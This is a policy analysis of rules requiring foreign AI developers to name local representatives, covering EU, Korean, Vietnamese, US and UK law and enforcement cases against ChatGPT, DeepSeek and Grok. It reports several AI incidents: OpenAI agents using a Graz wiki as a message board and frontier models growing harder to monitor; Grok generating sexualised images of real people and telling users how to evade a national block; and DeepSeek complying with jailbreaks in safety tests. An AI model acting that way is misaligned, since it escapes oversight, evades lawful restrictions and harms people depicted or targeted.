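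In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone or restricted a model so far.

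OpenAI has also filed at least one incident report with the Commission, after its agents used a wiki in Graz as a message board. The act requires such reports "without undue delay". OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the episode for weeks before confirming it publicly on 5 September, and Regnier would not say when the report arrived. Developers are therefore giving the Commission information they might otherwise have withheld, though outsiders cannot tell how complete or prompt it is.

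The Commission also may not have authority over the incidents. Bot Mutiny notes that legal experts disagree about whether the act applies to them. The likely difficulty is that the models were being tested inside the companies, while many of the act's duties apply only to models on the European market. Requiring a representative would not solve that problem, because it gives the AI Office someone to ask but does not expand the conduct the law covers.

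In these exchanges the Commission seems to have dealt with OpenAI and Anthropic directly, which is unsurprising because both were in close contact with it before it had any power to compel them. A representative should matter more for companies that do not respond to the Commission. If such a company has given a firm in Vienna a written mandate to represent it, the AI Office at least avoids the trouble German officials had when they spent months trying to deliver letters to Telegram in Dubai.

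The office also has few people to read the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or roughly one for each company it questioned in August. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups and researchers complained that the act's most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build its capacity to check them. A representative's file in Vienna consists of the same declarations.

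### South Korea's Article 36

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 36 requires a foreign AI company to name a representative if it has no address or office in the country and meets any one of four tests:

- It had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year.
- It had revenue of at least 10 billion won (roughly $7 million) from AI services.
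- It averaged at least one million Korean users a day in the last three months of the year.
- The Ministry of Science and ICT has fined it for ignoring an order to suspend or correct something.

Korean lawyer 이수경 points out in a 2026 column, *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, that the revenue tests use the year's average exchange rate. A weaker won could therefore make a company near the threshold subject to the duty even if it sold nothing more.

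The representative has three tasks. It submits the results of safety measures for the most advanced AI systems. It asks the ministry to confirm whether a system counts as "high-impact", meaning it could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. It also supports the safety measures that high-impact systems require, including by checking that the documents are accurate and up to date.

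Very few companies will have to submit safety results. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, the criteria for advanced systems include training with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. A company whose popular chatbot runs on another developer's model may need a representative in Seoul but have no safety results to submit.

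Almost anyone with a Korean address, including a foreigner, can be the representative, although the ministry's help desk advises choosing someone who can communicate well in Korean. The company must report the representative's name and contact details to the ministry and publish them on its website, so outsiders can check compliance more easily than in Europe. If the representative breaks the law while doing these tasks, the act treats the breach as the company's own.

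The fine for failing to appoint a representative is a flat 20 million won, about $14,000, whether it is a company's first offence or its third. The lawyer 이수경 regards this as strict, because Korean fines usually start low and rise with each offence. It is still trivial for a large developer. A company with 1 trillion won in revenue would pay 0.002% of that revenue. The maximum European fine for the same company would be 30 billion won, 1,500 times as much.

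The South Korean ministry is operating a grace period of at least a year, during which it generally defers investigations and fines unless AI has caused serious harm, such as a death or a human rights violation. An official told Son that only the punishment is deferred and that companies already have to comply.

### One complete filing

In spring 2026, Anthropic was the only foreign company that had reported a representative to the ministry. On 7 August, it was still the only one that had finished reporting one, according to 이 in ZDNet Korea. Google had submitted a form and was correcting it at the ministry's request. OpenAI had not filed, although an official had confirmed months earlier that the duty applies to it.

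The companies had several reasons to wait:

- They were already talking to the ministry. The large developers had discussed the law with officials since before it took effect, so a formal contact person may have seemed redundant.
- The rules might change. A bill from May would give priority to Korean subsidiaries as representatives, and people in the industry told 이 that some companies were timing their filings with this in mind.
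- The job was still vague. The National Information Society Agency, a public body, had only recently commissioned a study to define who may be a representative and what the work involves.
- Companies were still deciding how much authority to give their representatives.

These explanations are plausible, but they also applied to Anthropic, which filed anyway. Anthropic was preparing to open its Seoul office, which may have made it more eager to please the government.

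OpenAI's behaviour suggests that the lack of a real deadline mattered a great deal. It named its Korean subsidiary as its representative under the country's privacy law on 1 April, one day before that law's deadline. Four months later it had still not filed under the AI Basic Act, which carries the same fine of 20 million won. The main difference was that the privacy regulator had set a date and checked who complied, while the science ministry had announced that it would not fine anyone for a year.

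The comparison is imperfect because the privacy law only required OpenAI to change a name in its privacy policy, whereas the AI Basic Act required it to file a form and trust someone with reports on the safety of its models. That could take its lawyers longer. But OpenAI met the privacy law's deadline with one day to spare, so it probably could have met the AI Basic Act's deadline too.

The ministry planned to meet with the main foreign companies before the end of 2026 to hear why they were late and urge them to file. It was already in working contact with them, one official told 이, but still wanted the formal procedure finished. The grace period could end as early as January 2027, and the number of filings around then will be a better test of the law than the August count.

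### Korea's e-commerce rule

From 21 January 2027, OpenAI will also need a representative under a third Korean law, the Act on Consumer Protection in Electronic Commerce, which will require one from large foreign companies that sell to Koreans online. Lee (2026), in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*, reports that Korea's Fair Trade Commission counts OpenAI among these companies, along with Apple, Google and Alibaba.

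The e-commerce rule applies to companies with worldwide sales of at least 1 trillion won or an average of one million Korean users a month. It also applies to a company that has seriously harmed consumers, or seems likely to, if the commission has ordered it to hand over information after a violation. The AI Basic Act's user threshold is one million a day, which is much harder to reach.

The representative will receive legal notices and handle consumer disputes. A Korean who cannot get a refund for a ChatGPT subscription, for example, would have someone in the country to contact. The representative will probably handle such complaints more often than it reports on the safety of frontier models.

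The commission met OpenAI, Alibaba and Temu on 28 October to explain the rule. It is offering a three-month grace period to help companies adjust, but the deadline for appointing a representative has not changed, and an official warned that companies that miss it will face immediate investigation. The science ministry's message is less firm. If OpenAI appoints a representative for its online sales by 21 January but still has none under the AI Basic Act, difficulty finding one is unlikely to be the reason.

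### Vietnam, the United States and Britain

Vietnam's AI law, passed in December 2025, took effect in March 2026. Foreign companies that provide high-risk AI systems in Vietnam must have a contact point there. If a system needs official certification before use, the company must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative in the country. These requirements match the burden to the risk more closely than Korea's revenue tests do.

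Two American senators, Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, proposed a similar requirement in September 2025. Their AI LEAD Act would let people harmed by AI systems sue the developers under product liability rules. Foreign developers would have to designate an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before offering their systems there. The agent would do much less than a European representative. Its main use would be to let Americans sue a Chinese developer, for example, without sending documents through Beijing. The bill also makes it harder for the United States to argue that such requirements are unfair to foreign companies in principle.

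Britain's government took a different approach in October 2026, when it added a clause on AI to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith, the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refuse. A developer could fall within the bill's scope as a critical supplier if a British energy company or data centre uses its model. This could include the developer of an open-weight model that someone else had built on.

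Smith objects that the government introduced such a broad power at the last substantive stage for amendments, when Parliament had almost no time to examine it. The clause depends more on British customers than on a representative. If a developer refused an inspection, ministers would most obviously put pressure on the power company that buys from it. The power company is again a local intermediary in Goldsmith and Wu's sense and, unlike a hired firm in London, it is a source of revenue that matters to the developer.

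### Do these duties make AI safer?

ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, argues in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* that Article 36 applies to foreign companies based on their size when the test should be risk. It wants lawmakers to drop the revenue and user thresholds and apply stricter oversight only to high-impact systems, whether the company behind them is foreign or Korean. It also asked for a grace period before any fines, and the ministry has since provided one.

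The criticism of the thresholds is largely right. A foreign company with 1 trillion won in revenue from selling printers needs a representative if it also offers an AI service in Korea, while a small lab with a dangerous model and few customers does not. Revenue and user numbers measure how many people a company could affect at once, but they are very little help in judging how severe the harm could be.

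The complaint about unequal treatment is weaker. A Korean company does not need a representative because the ministry can already write to its office, inspect it and fine it. Requiring a foreign competitor to name a representative gives the ministry part of the same access. The requirement would be unfair if the representative had to do things that Korean companies do not, but its tasks under Article 36 come from safety duties that apply to both Korean and foreign companies.

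Korean regulators present the representative as a channel to foreign companies, and they mostly do not claim that it makes an AI system safer. A science ministry official told 이 that the purpose is to connect the foreign headquarters with the government, and the ministry sees the appointment as the minimum needed to give regulators and users an official point of contact. The Fair Trade Commission similarly expects a "legally effective channel" that will help with disputes it has struggled to resolve. A representative can meet these modest aims.

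European lawmakers were more ambitious, since Article 54 requires the representative to check the developer's safety work and resign if something is wrong. That could improve safety if representatives had the expertise to find problems and the independence to report them, but a firm that depends on the developer for its fees, documents and understanding of the model is unlikely to have either. The AI Office's own evaluations are a more promising way to find problems, if it can hire enough people to do them.

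Critics of regulation also argue that it delays access to new models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, compared with the United States. Britain had no AI law like the EU's, so the AI Act is unlikely to explain the whole EU figure. The requirement to appoint a representative probably explains almost none of it, because a developer can hire one in a few weeks for far less than it spends on testing a frontier model.

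## How regulators have dealt with foreign AI products

Several governments acted against foreign AI companies before any AI law required those companies to appoint a local representative. Italy acted against OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023 and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025. South Korea got DeepSeek to suspend downloads, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026. OpenAI had a European representative when Italy acted against it, but DeepSeek did not, so the two Italian cases allow a rough comparison.

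### ChatGPT leaves Italy and comes back

On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, e-mail addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, 440 of them in Italy. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data, told people too little about this use, and did not check users' ages.

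OpenAI had no office in the EU but had named a representative in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), according to the Italian news agency AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, gave the company 20 days to report the steps it had taken. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy and on 3 April emailed an offer to meet. Two days later, its top managers spoke to the authority's board by video.

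On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met seven conditions by the end of the month. Two more had later deadlines. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists all nine. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day, 29 days after the order. By then the company had:

- published a notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data, and linked to its privacy policy from the sign-up page;
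- given Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data or asking for its deletion;
- let users opt out of having their conversations used for training;
- asked new users for their date of birth, turned away anyone who gave an age under 13, and made older children confirm that a parent had agreed.

These changes affected the service around the model, and there is no sign that OpenAI retrained the model. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), OpenAI later told the authority that it could not exclude personal information from training in advance, because the model needed it to learn how language works. Where OpenAI could not correct a false statement about someone, it would stop ChatGPT from giving information about that person. The age check depended on children telling the truth. In September OpenAI chose an outside company, Yoti, to verify ages from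 a selfie or identity document, but only for users in Italy.

OpenAI did not satisfy the remaining condition, which required it to agree on an information campaign with the Garante and run it on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online by 15 May. On the day of the deadline, it pointed to a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, notices in two papers and a page on its website. The Garante objected strongly because nobody had consulted it. OpenAI then offered broadcasts, which the Garante also considered inadequate. OpenAI had met every condition for restoring ChatGPT, but this one fell due after the service had returned. That suggests the ban was the main reason OpenAI met the earlier conditions, though it may also have misunderstood what the Garante wanted from the campaign.

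OpenAI's representative had no visible part in the company's dealings with the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. OpenAI's managers dealt with the Garante themselves within days of losing access to Italian users. A representative could have received the order, but the Garante had no trouble getting the company to respond.

OpenAI also had little revenue at stake in Italy. Dataconomy's *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT* (2024) reports that OpenAI complained that the Garante's later €15 million fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period. That implies revenue of a little over €750,000. OpenAI was probably more worried that other European authorities would copy the ban, and in April 2023 those authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT.

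### An office in Dublin defeats a fine in Rome

The Garante announced the €15 million fine in December 2024. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the data breach to it, lacked a legal basis for training when it launched ChatGPT, and broken the rules on transparency and age checks. It also penalised OpenAI for the failed campaign and ordered a new six-month one.

OpenAI appealed the €15 million fine and asked the court to suspend it during the appeal. The court agreed on condition that a bank or insurer guarantee the full amount, and OpenAI provided the guarantee in May 2025, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The Italian state could therefore have collected the money if OpenAI had lost. None of the regulators that fined Clearview AI was in as strong a position to collect. OpenAI wanted to keep doing business in Europe, so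 it had a reason to challenge the fine in court rather than ignore it.

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on the basis of the GDPR's "one-stop shop", without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. If a company has an establishment in the EU, the authority in the country where it is established normally leads cases about processing that affects people in several member states. If it has no EU establishment, each national authority can act for its own territory.

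OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian ban. The Irish authority recognised it as an establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings and almost nine months before the Garante decided on the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by February 2024, and had sent Ireland the documents on those that were continuing. The court disagreed, citing a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made its final decision. It also noted that other national authorities had handed their ChatGPT files to Ireland.

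The court also argued, on practical grounds, that if an authority's power depended on whether a breach was finished, a judge would have to examine the breach before knowing whether the authority could investigate it.

AI-Regulation's *Establish, Then Escape?*, from a research group in Grenoble, finds the Court of Rome's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive. It argues that which authority can act should depend on whether the breach was over or still continuing, and doubts that Ireland could gain power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If Ireland could not, the ruling may leave no European authority able to punish what OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), from the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm, expects Ireland to take over the case. The 2019 opinion supports that expectation because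 it describes the same proceedings continuing under a new authority, but the opinion is guidance and the EU's Court of Justice has not settled the point. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), no other European authority has published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

The case shows that European law treats a representative differently from an establishment. In June 2023, OpenAI's *Privacy policy* (2023) named the Irish subsidiary as its representative in the EEA, while the American company remained responsible for users' data. Having a representative in Ireland did not limit which authorities could pursue OpenAI. Eight months later, Ireland recognised the same subsidiary as an establishment, and Italy lost its case.

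A local office usually gives a state more leverage than a hired representative does. Within the EU, however, an office in one country can take power away from the other 26 member states. Italy would still have had some options. The court pointed out that the GDPR lets a national authority take urgent provisional measures even when another country's regulator leads the case, so a short emergency ban like Italy's in 2023 might survive a legal challenge where a fine would not.

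### DeepSeek tells Italy that the GDPR does not apply

DeepSeek's chatbot became one of the most downloaded apps in the world in late January 2025. According to its privacy policy, it stored users' data in China, and DeepSeek had no office or representative in the EU. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot what data they collected, on what legal basis, and where they kept it.

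DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The app was gone from the stores, but the website still worked in Italy, and so did the app for people who had already registered. On 30 January the Garante prohibited DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data (Christakis and Raj, 2026, *DeepSeek One Year Later*).

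Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, contacted both OpenAI and DeepSeek under the GDPR, and both responded quickly. OpenAI negotiated, while DeepSeek denied that the Garante had any power over it. This difference is not good evidence that OpenAI's representative mattered, because a company that names a representative under the GDPR has already accepted that the law applies to it and might have cooperated without one. OpenAI also wanted European customers, whereas DeepSeek told the Garante that it did not want Italian ones.

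DeepSeek named an EU representative in late May 2025, about four months after Italy banned it. *DeepSeek and the China data question*, by the law professor Théodore Christakis, reports that it did so only after the Greek authority took enforcement action. A regulator thus got a reluctant company with no European office to appoint a representative, which the Dutch authority apparently failed to do with Locatefamily.com.

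The appointment resolved little. Italy's ban was still in force a year after the Garante imposed it. DeepSeek continued to store Europeans' data in China and had not explained what access the Chinese authorities might have to it. The company had made some changes, but at least one came before the appointment. On 14 February it added a section for European users to its policy, acknowledging where its servers were. The policy now also lets them opt out of having their data used for training, though Christakis doubts that regulators can check whether DeepSeek honours such requests.

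### South Korea gets a suspension and a relaunch

South Korea's privacy commission sent DeepSeek questions on 31 January 2025, the day after the Italian ban. DeepSeek named a Korean representative on 10 February. Four days later it admitted that it had partly neglected Korean privacy law when it launched its service worldwide. On 15 February it suspended new downloads in the country at the commission's suggestion. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open.

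The commission found that DeepSeek had been sending what users typed, without their consent, to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, an affiliate of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek blocked those transfers and let users keep their data out of training. Downloads resumed on 28 April, a little over ten weeks after they had stopped.

Among the AI disputes, DeepSeek's is the strongest evidence that a representative gives a state leverage, but the appointment could just as easily have been the first result of a decision to cooperate. Within a week of appointing a representative, DeepSeek had admitted fault and suspended downloads. However, it made the appointment ten days after the commission's first letter and just after Italy banned its service, and a representative four days into the job is unlikely to have persuaded the company to make an admission it did not already want to make.

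Christakis and Raj attribute DeepSeek's better behaviour in Korea partly to the reputation of the commission, which had previously ordered companies to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. Such an order is a much more serious threat to an AI developer than a fine it might never pay. Christakis and Raj also cite market incentives and differences in how the two systems hold companies accountable. The commission probably also encouraged cooperation by offering DeepSeek a route back into the app stores within weeks and letting existing users keep using the app. Italy had made OpenAI a similar offer in 2023, but only after OpenAI asked to talk.

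DeepSeek grew quickly despite losing the Italian market. Its downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after it released its R1 model in January 2025, and Microsoft researchers estimated its market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia. Its share in Western countries stayed low. Christakis and Raj conclude that European regulators protected their own residents but did not slow DeepSeek's growth elsewhere. Other factors, including government bans on official devices and strong American competitors, may explain much of its low share in the West.

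### Berlin asks Apple and Google for help

In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to stop sending German users' data to China unlawfully or withdraw its app from German stores. DeepSeek did neither. On 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act and asked them to consider removing it.

Apple and Google both declined to remove DeepSeek's app, according to Christakis. DeepSeek had already named an EU representative whom the Berlin commissioner could contact, but the commissioner still thought the app stores were a better prospect. Apple and Google are local intermediaries of the kind Goldsmith and Wu described, and they had removed apps for Russia and India, but Berlin only made a request. Under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, anyone can notify a platform of content they believe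 is illegal, and the platform decides whether to act.

AI-Regulation's *AI, Data Transfers, and the DSA* summarises Christakis's view that the commissioner used the wrong tool. Article 9 of the DSA covers authorities' orders, which must give reasons, be specific and proportionate, and allow an appeal. Christakis thinks regulators should use such orders only against companies that have no European establishment and refuse to cooperate, and only after the GDPR's own procedures have failed. DeepSeek seems close to that description.

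He also thinks the commissioner's legal argument was weak. The GDPR restricts "transfers" of personal data to countries without adequate protection. If a German hospital sends patient records to a company in Shanghai, that is a transfer. But when someone in Berlin types a question into DeepSeek, the data goes straight from the user to the Chinese company, and the EDPB's guidelines do not count such direct collection as a transfer. Other parts of the GDPR still apply, including its rules on security and legal basis. Apple and Google would have had to judge this dispute themselves before removing the app, and they understandably did not want to.

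### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

At the end of December 2025, people on X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and it produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including children. Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, demanding effective safeguards. It found their replies inadequate because the companies relied mainly on users to report the images afterwards.

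On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, the first country to do so, and summoned X to explain itself. Malaysia followed on 11 January and announced two days later that it would take legal action. Neither block fully prevented access. Grok's account on X told Malaysian users they could get around the restriction with a VPN or by changing a network setting.

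On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, and would stop generating such images of real people in places where they were illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after a 12-day block, saying that X had introduced the safeguards it wanted. Indonesia ended its 22-day block on 1 February, based on a letter from X describing its measures, and warned that it could block Grok again.

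Local presence does not seem to have been a condition for ending either block. Since January 2025, Malaysia has required social media platforms with at least eight million users in the country to hold a licence, but X had said it had fewer. The Malaysian authorities were able to demand changes from X and xAI by writing to them, and to restrict Grok when the response did not satisfy them.

It is hard to tell how much Indonesia's and Malaysia's blocks on Grok contributed to X's new restrictions. X announced them four days after Indonesia acted, which is consistent with the blocks having had an effect. But Britain's Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, California's attorney general opened one on the 14th, and the European Commission had already told X to preserve documents about Grok. X had more to lose in those places than in Malaysia. The blocks probably made the pressure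 on X stronger and more urgent, but X might well have made the same changes without them.

When Reuters reporters tested Grok after the new restrictions, it still produced sexualised images in many cases, even when they told it the person had not consented. Both governments had restored access by the time Reuters published its results in early February.

In November 2025, Indonesia's communications ministry told 25 unregistered online services, including OpenAI, to register and warned that it could block them. It had blocked Steam and PayPal in 2022 for failing to meet the same requirement, which OpenAI could meet without a local office or representative. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since registered, but Indonesia does not appear to have blocked ChatGPT. Blocking it would have affected many students and office workers, as the ministry knew from its experience with PayPal.

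### Did representatives make a difference?

| Case | Representative | Establishment | Sanction | Response | Change in product or model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Yes | None recognised until 2024 | Ban on processing data | Offer to meet in 4 days, service back in 29 | Privacy notices, opt-outs, age checks |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | None until late May | None | Ban on processing data | Denial in 1 day, no settlement after a year | App withdrawn from Italian stores, later a training opt-out |
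| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | Named 10 days after first questions | No known role | Suspension of downloads | Suspended in 15 days, relaunched after ten weeks | Training opt-out, some data transfers stopped |
| DeepSeek, Berlin, 2025 | Yes, by the time of the notice | None | Request to app stores | Apple and Google declined | None known |
| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | No known role | No known role | Block for 22 days | New limits 4 days into the block | Limits on sexualised images |
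| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | No known role | No known role | Block for 12 days | New limits 3 days into the block | Same limits |
| ChatGPT, Indonesia, from 2025 | Not required | Not required | Threat of a block | Unclear | None known |

In two of these cases, companies with a representative cooperated. But xAI changed Grok without any visible help from a representative, and DeepSeek had a representative when it did not meet Berlin's demands. Companies with a representative did not consistently reply faster either, and the fastest reply in any of the cases was DeepSeek's refusal to Italy.

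A handful of cases is too few to isolate the effect of having a representative. OpenAI differed from DeepSeek in its home country, its plans for Europe and its willingness to accept European law, and any of these could explain why it negotiated. The Korean and Italian cases at least involve the same company within a few weeks, but the two regulators offered it different terms. A better test would compare companies that a regulator treated alike, some of which had a representative for reasons unrelated to their willingness to cooperate. Korea's revenue and user thresholds could eventually make this comparison possible, because companies just above and just below them should be similar in most other ways.

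The disputes were also about privacy and harmful content, which are easier to regulate from abroad than the safety of a frontier model. An official in Rome can open ChatGPT and check for a privacy notice, and one in Jakarta can test whether Grok will produce a prohibited image. But they can't tell from a chatbot's public page whether its developer has properly tested the model for help with biological weapons, or whether somebody could steal it. The companies could also make most of the changes by adding a form or a filter.

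The privacy cases against DeepSeek had little to do with the safety of its models. In October 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests that used 17 well-known tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Christakis reports that under these tricks DeepSeek's models complied with between 94% and 100% of overtly malicious requests, in areas including harmful biology and hacking, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models. The centre ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers, which anyone can do because DeepSeek publishes them for download. Those copies would behave the same even if DeepSeek met every demand that Italy and South Korea made about its users' data.

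## What the record predicts for frontier developers

No host state appears to have made a foreign frontier developer retrain a model or stop training one. The disputes over social networks and chatbots still help predict what would happen if a state tried, because a developer, like those companies, would compare what it would lose by complying with what the state could realistically take from it.

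### A simple decision model

Suppose a government makes a demand of a foreign company. The company should comply if

C < pkF + qmRt + L

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | Cost of complying with the demand |
| p | Chance that the state imposes a fine |
| k | Chance that it then collects the fine |
| F | Size of the fine |
| q | Chance that the state blocks or restricts the product |
| m | Profit margin on local revenue |
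| R | Yearly revenue in the state |
| t | Length of the restriction, in years |
| L | Expected loss from the risk to local staff and assets |

The term pkF is the fine the company expects to pay, and qmRt is the profit it expects to lose to restrictions. For Clearview AI, k is close to zero, so European regulators could add millions to F without giving the company a reason to obey. X seems to have given in to Brazil mainly because of the profit it expected to lose, qmRt.

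The company has to guess q, the probability that the state will enforce its threat. The threat is credible only if enforcing it would harm the state less than backing down. Let E be the harm from enforcing and B the harm from backing down. E includes the harm to local users who lose the product and any retaliation by the company's home government. B includes the harm the state wanted to prevent and the damage to the credibility of its next threat. If E is greater than B, a well-informed company will put q near zero, whatever the statute allows.

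The formula leaves out a company's reputation and its wish to stay on good terms with a government. Both reduce the burden of complying (C) and can make it negative, as they may have done when Anthropic named its Korean representative early.

### Korea's fine and its power to suspend

South Korea's fine for having no representative is 20 million won. For a company that just meets the threshold of 10 billion won in AI-service revenue, and is assumed to earn all of it in Korea, the fine is 0.2% of that revenue. Assuming a law firm charges 10 million won a year to act as representative, the fine alone justifies hiring one only if the company thinks it will probably have to pay. During the grace period, the chance of having to pay is close to zero.

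The fine is negligible for the largest developers. OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion in 2025 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*), so it took in the equivalent of the Korean fine about every 34 seconds. Digital Today reports that OpenAI has said it will also follow the AI Basic Act's rule on representatives, but it risks little by promising this while the ministry isn't fining anyone.

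The ministry also has the stronger power to order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley. If the company at the threshold has a 50% profit margin, its daily profit is about 13.7 million won, so a week's suspension would cost it about 96 million won.

But Cooley puts the maximum fine for violating a suspension order at 30 million won. The company would lose more by obeying the order for a week than by ignoring it and paying the fine. To enforce a suspension against a company that refused to comply, the ministry would need help from network operators or app stores. It seems unlikely to seek that help soon, since the International Trade Administration describes the ministry's approach as "minimum regulation".

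### A European example

The EU can threaten much more. Take an invented developer with a turnover of €20 billion, a fifth of it (€4 billion) from Europe. The maximum fine under the AI Act is 3% of turnover, or €600 million. Assume that a developer that refuses a demand faces:

- a 20% chance that the Commission imposes the maximum fine (p);
- a 10% chance that it restricts the developer's models (q), for three months (t = 0.25);
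- no risk to staff or other assets (L = 0).

The table gives the expected cost of refusing, depending on how likely the Commission is to collect the fine and how profitable the European business is.

| Chance of collection (k) | 10% margin | 30% margin | 50% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €22 million | €42 million | €62 million |
| 50% | €70 million | €90 million | €110 million |
| 90% | €118 million | €138 million | €158 million |

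In the middle cell, for example, the expected fine is 20% × 50% × €600 million = €60 million, and the expected lost profit is 10% × 30% × €4 billion × 0.25 = €30 million.

The probabilities are guesses, and regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, but some conclusions don't depend much on the exact numbers. If a representative costs €1 million a year, the developer should appoint one in all nine cells. If the Commission demands something that costs €100 million, such as a long delay to a release, the developer should agree in only four.

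Under these assumptions, the Commission's ability to collect also matters more than the developer's profit margin in Europe. Raising the chance of collection from 10% to 90% adds €96 million to the cost of refusing, while raising the margin from 10% to 50% adds €40 million. If the developer puts the chance of a restriction higher, at 30%, the same change in margin adds €120 million and matters more than collection.

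### What margin do AI developers make?

Frontier developers appear to have no profit to lose. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, far more than its revenue, and was still making heavy losses in November 2026, according to Euronews' *OpenAI reports steep losses despite quarterly revenue rise* (2026). Anthropic had an operating margin of -3% in the third quarter of 2026, or an adjusted margin of 15% excluding costs such as paying staff in shares. These figures come from Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*, which draws on the prospectus for the company's planned stock market listing.

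But the company's overall margin understates the profit a developer would lose by leaving Europe. The developer would still pay to train its models, so it would save only the cost of serving Europeans. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, so even if all of that spending had gone on serving customers, 42% of revenue would have been left. Some of the spending went on training, so the margin on an extra customer is probably higher, at least before sales and support costs. A margin of 30% to 50% therefore seems more realistic than 10%.

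AI developers do have a way to limit their losses from a government block that social networks lack, since they can use the idle chips to serve customers elsewhere. Twitter could not have offset the loss of its Turkish users this way. Computing power is scarce enough that Anthropic spent about $5 billion in the quarter on expensive short-term capacity, so it could recover part of the loss by putting blocked capacity to use in other countries.

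A stock market listing works in the other direction, because investors pay for expected growth. Stan reports that OpenAI is aiming for a $1 trillion valuation. If a European restriction lowered that by 1%, OpenAI's owners would lose $10 billion, many times the largest figure in the table.

### Would the state go through with it?

Suppose European customers get twice as much value from the invented developer's models as they pay for them. During a three-month restriction, they would lose €2 billion in value and save €1 billion in fees, so E would be at least €1 billion. If rival models could make up 80% of the loss, E would fall to €200 million.

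Few governments would accept either consequence just because a company had failed to name a representative, but they might well do so if its model had helped someone attack hospitals. Turkey avoided this problem by starting with penalties that did little harm to the public. The Commission has fewer mild penalties available once a developer has shown that it will ignore fines.

Competition between developers makes a restriction on one of them easier to bear. Companies often use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and move work between them as new versions come out, according to Sacra. A government could therefore restrict one and expect many businesses to cope. If it restricted both, it would be closer to the position Nepal was in after blocking almost every social network at once.

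The effect of retaliation is harder to estimate. Host states can lose access to the newest models, as the American order of June 2026 showed. A government that relies on those models for its own cyber defence has a high E even if its consumers would hardly notice a block.

### An American developer with local offices

OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices abroad, and Anthropic has important customers in Korea. 이 reports that the internet company Naver uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, throughout its engineering organisation, and that Samsung SDS, LG CNS, Nexon and Hanwha Solutions also use Anthropic's products.

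How much revenue such countries provide is unclear. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, according to Malay Mail (2025). But consumer use is a poor guide to revenue, because about 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026, and many of them may be American. No public breakdown of its revenue by region seems to exist.

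For this kind of developer, k is fairly high even if its subsidiary holds little cash, because European businesses owe it money that a court could order them to pay to the authorities instead. L is lower than one might expect, because developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies and so own few servers that a state could seize. That may change, as Anthropic's head in Korea told reporters that the company was considering local infrastructure for customers with sensitive data.

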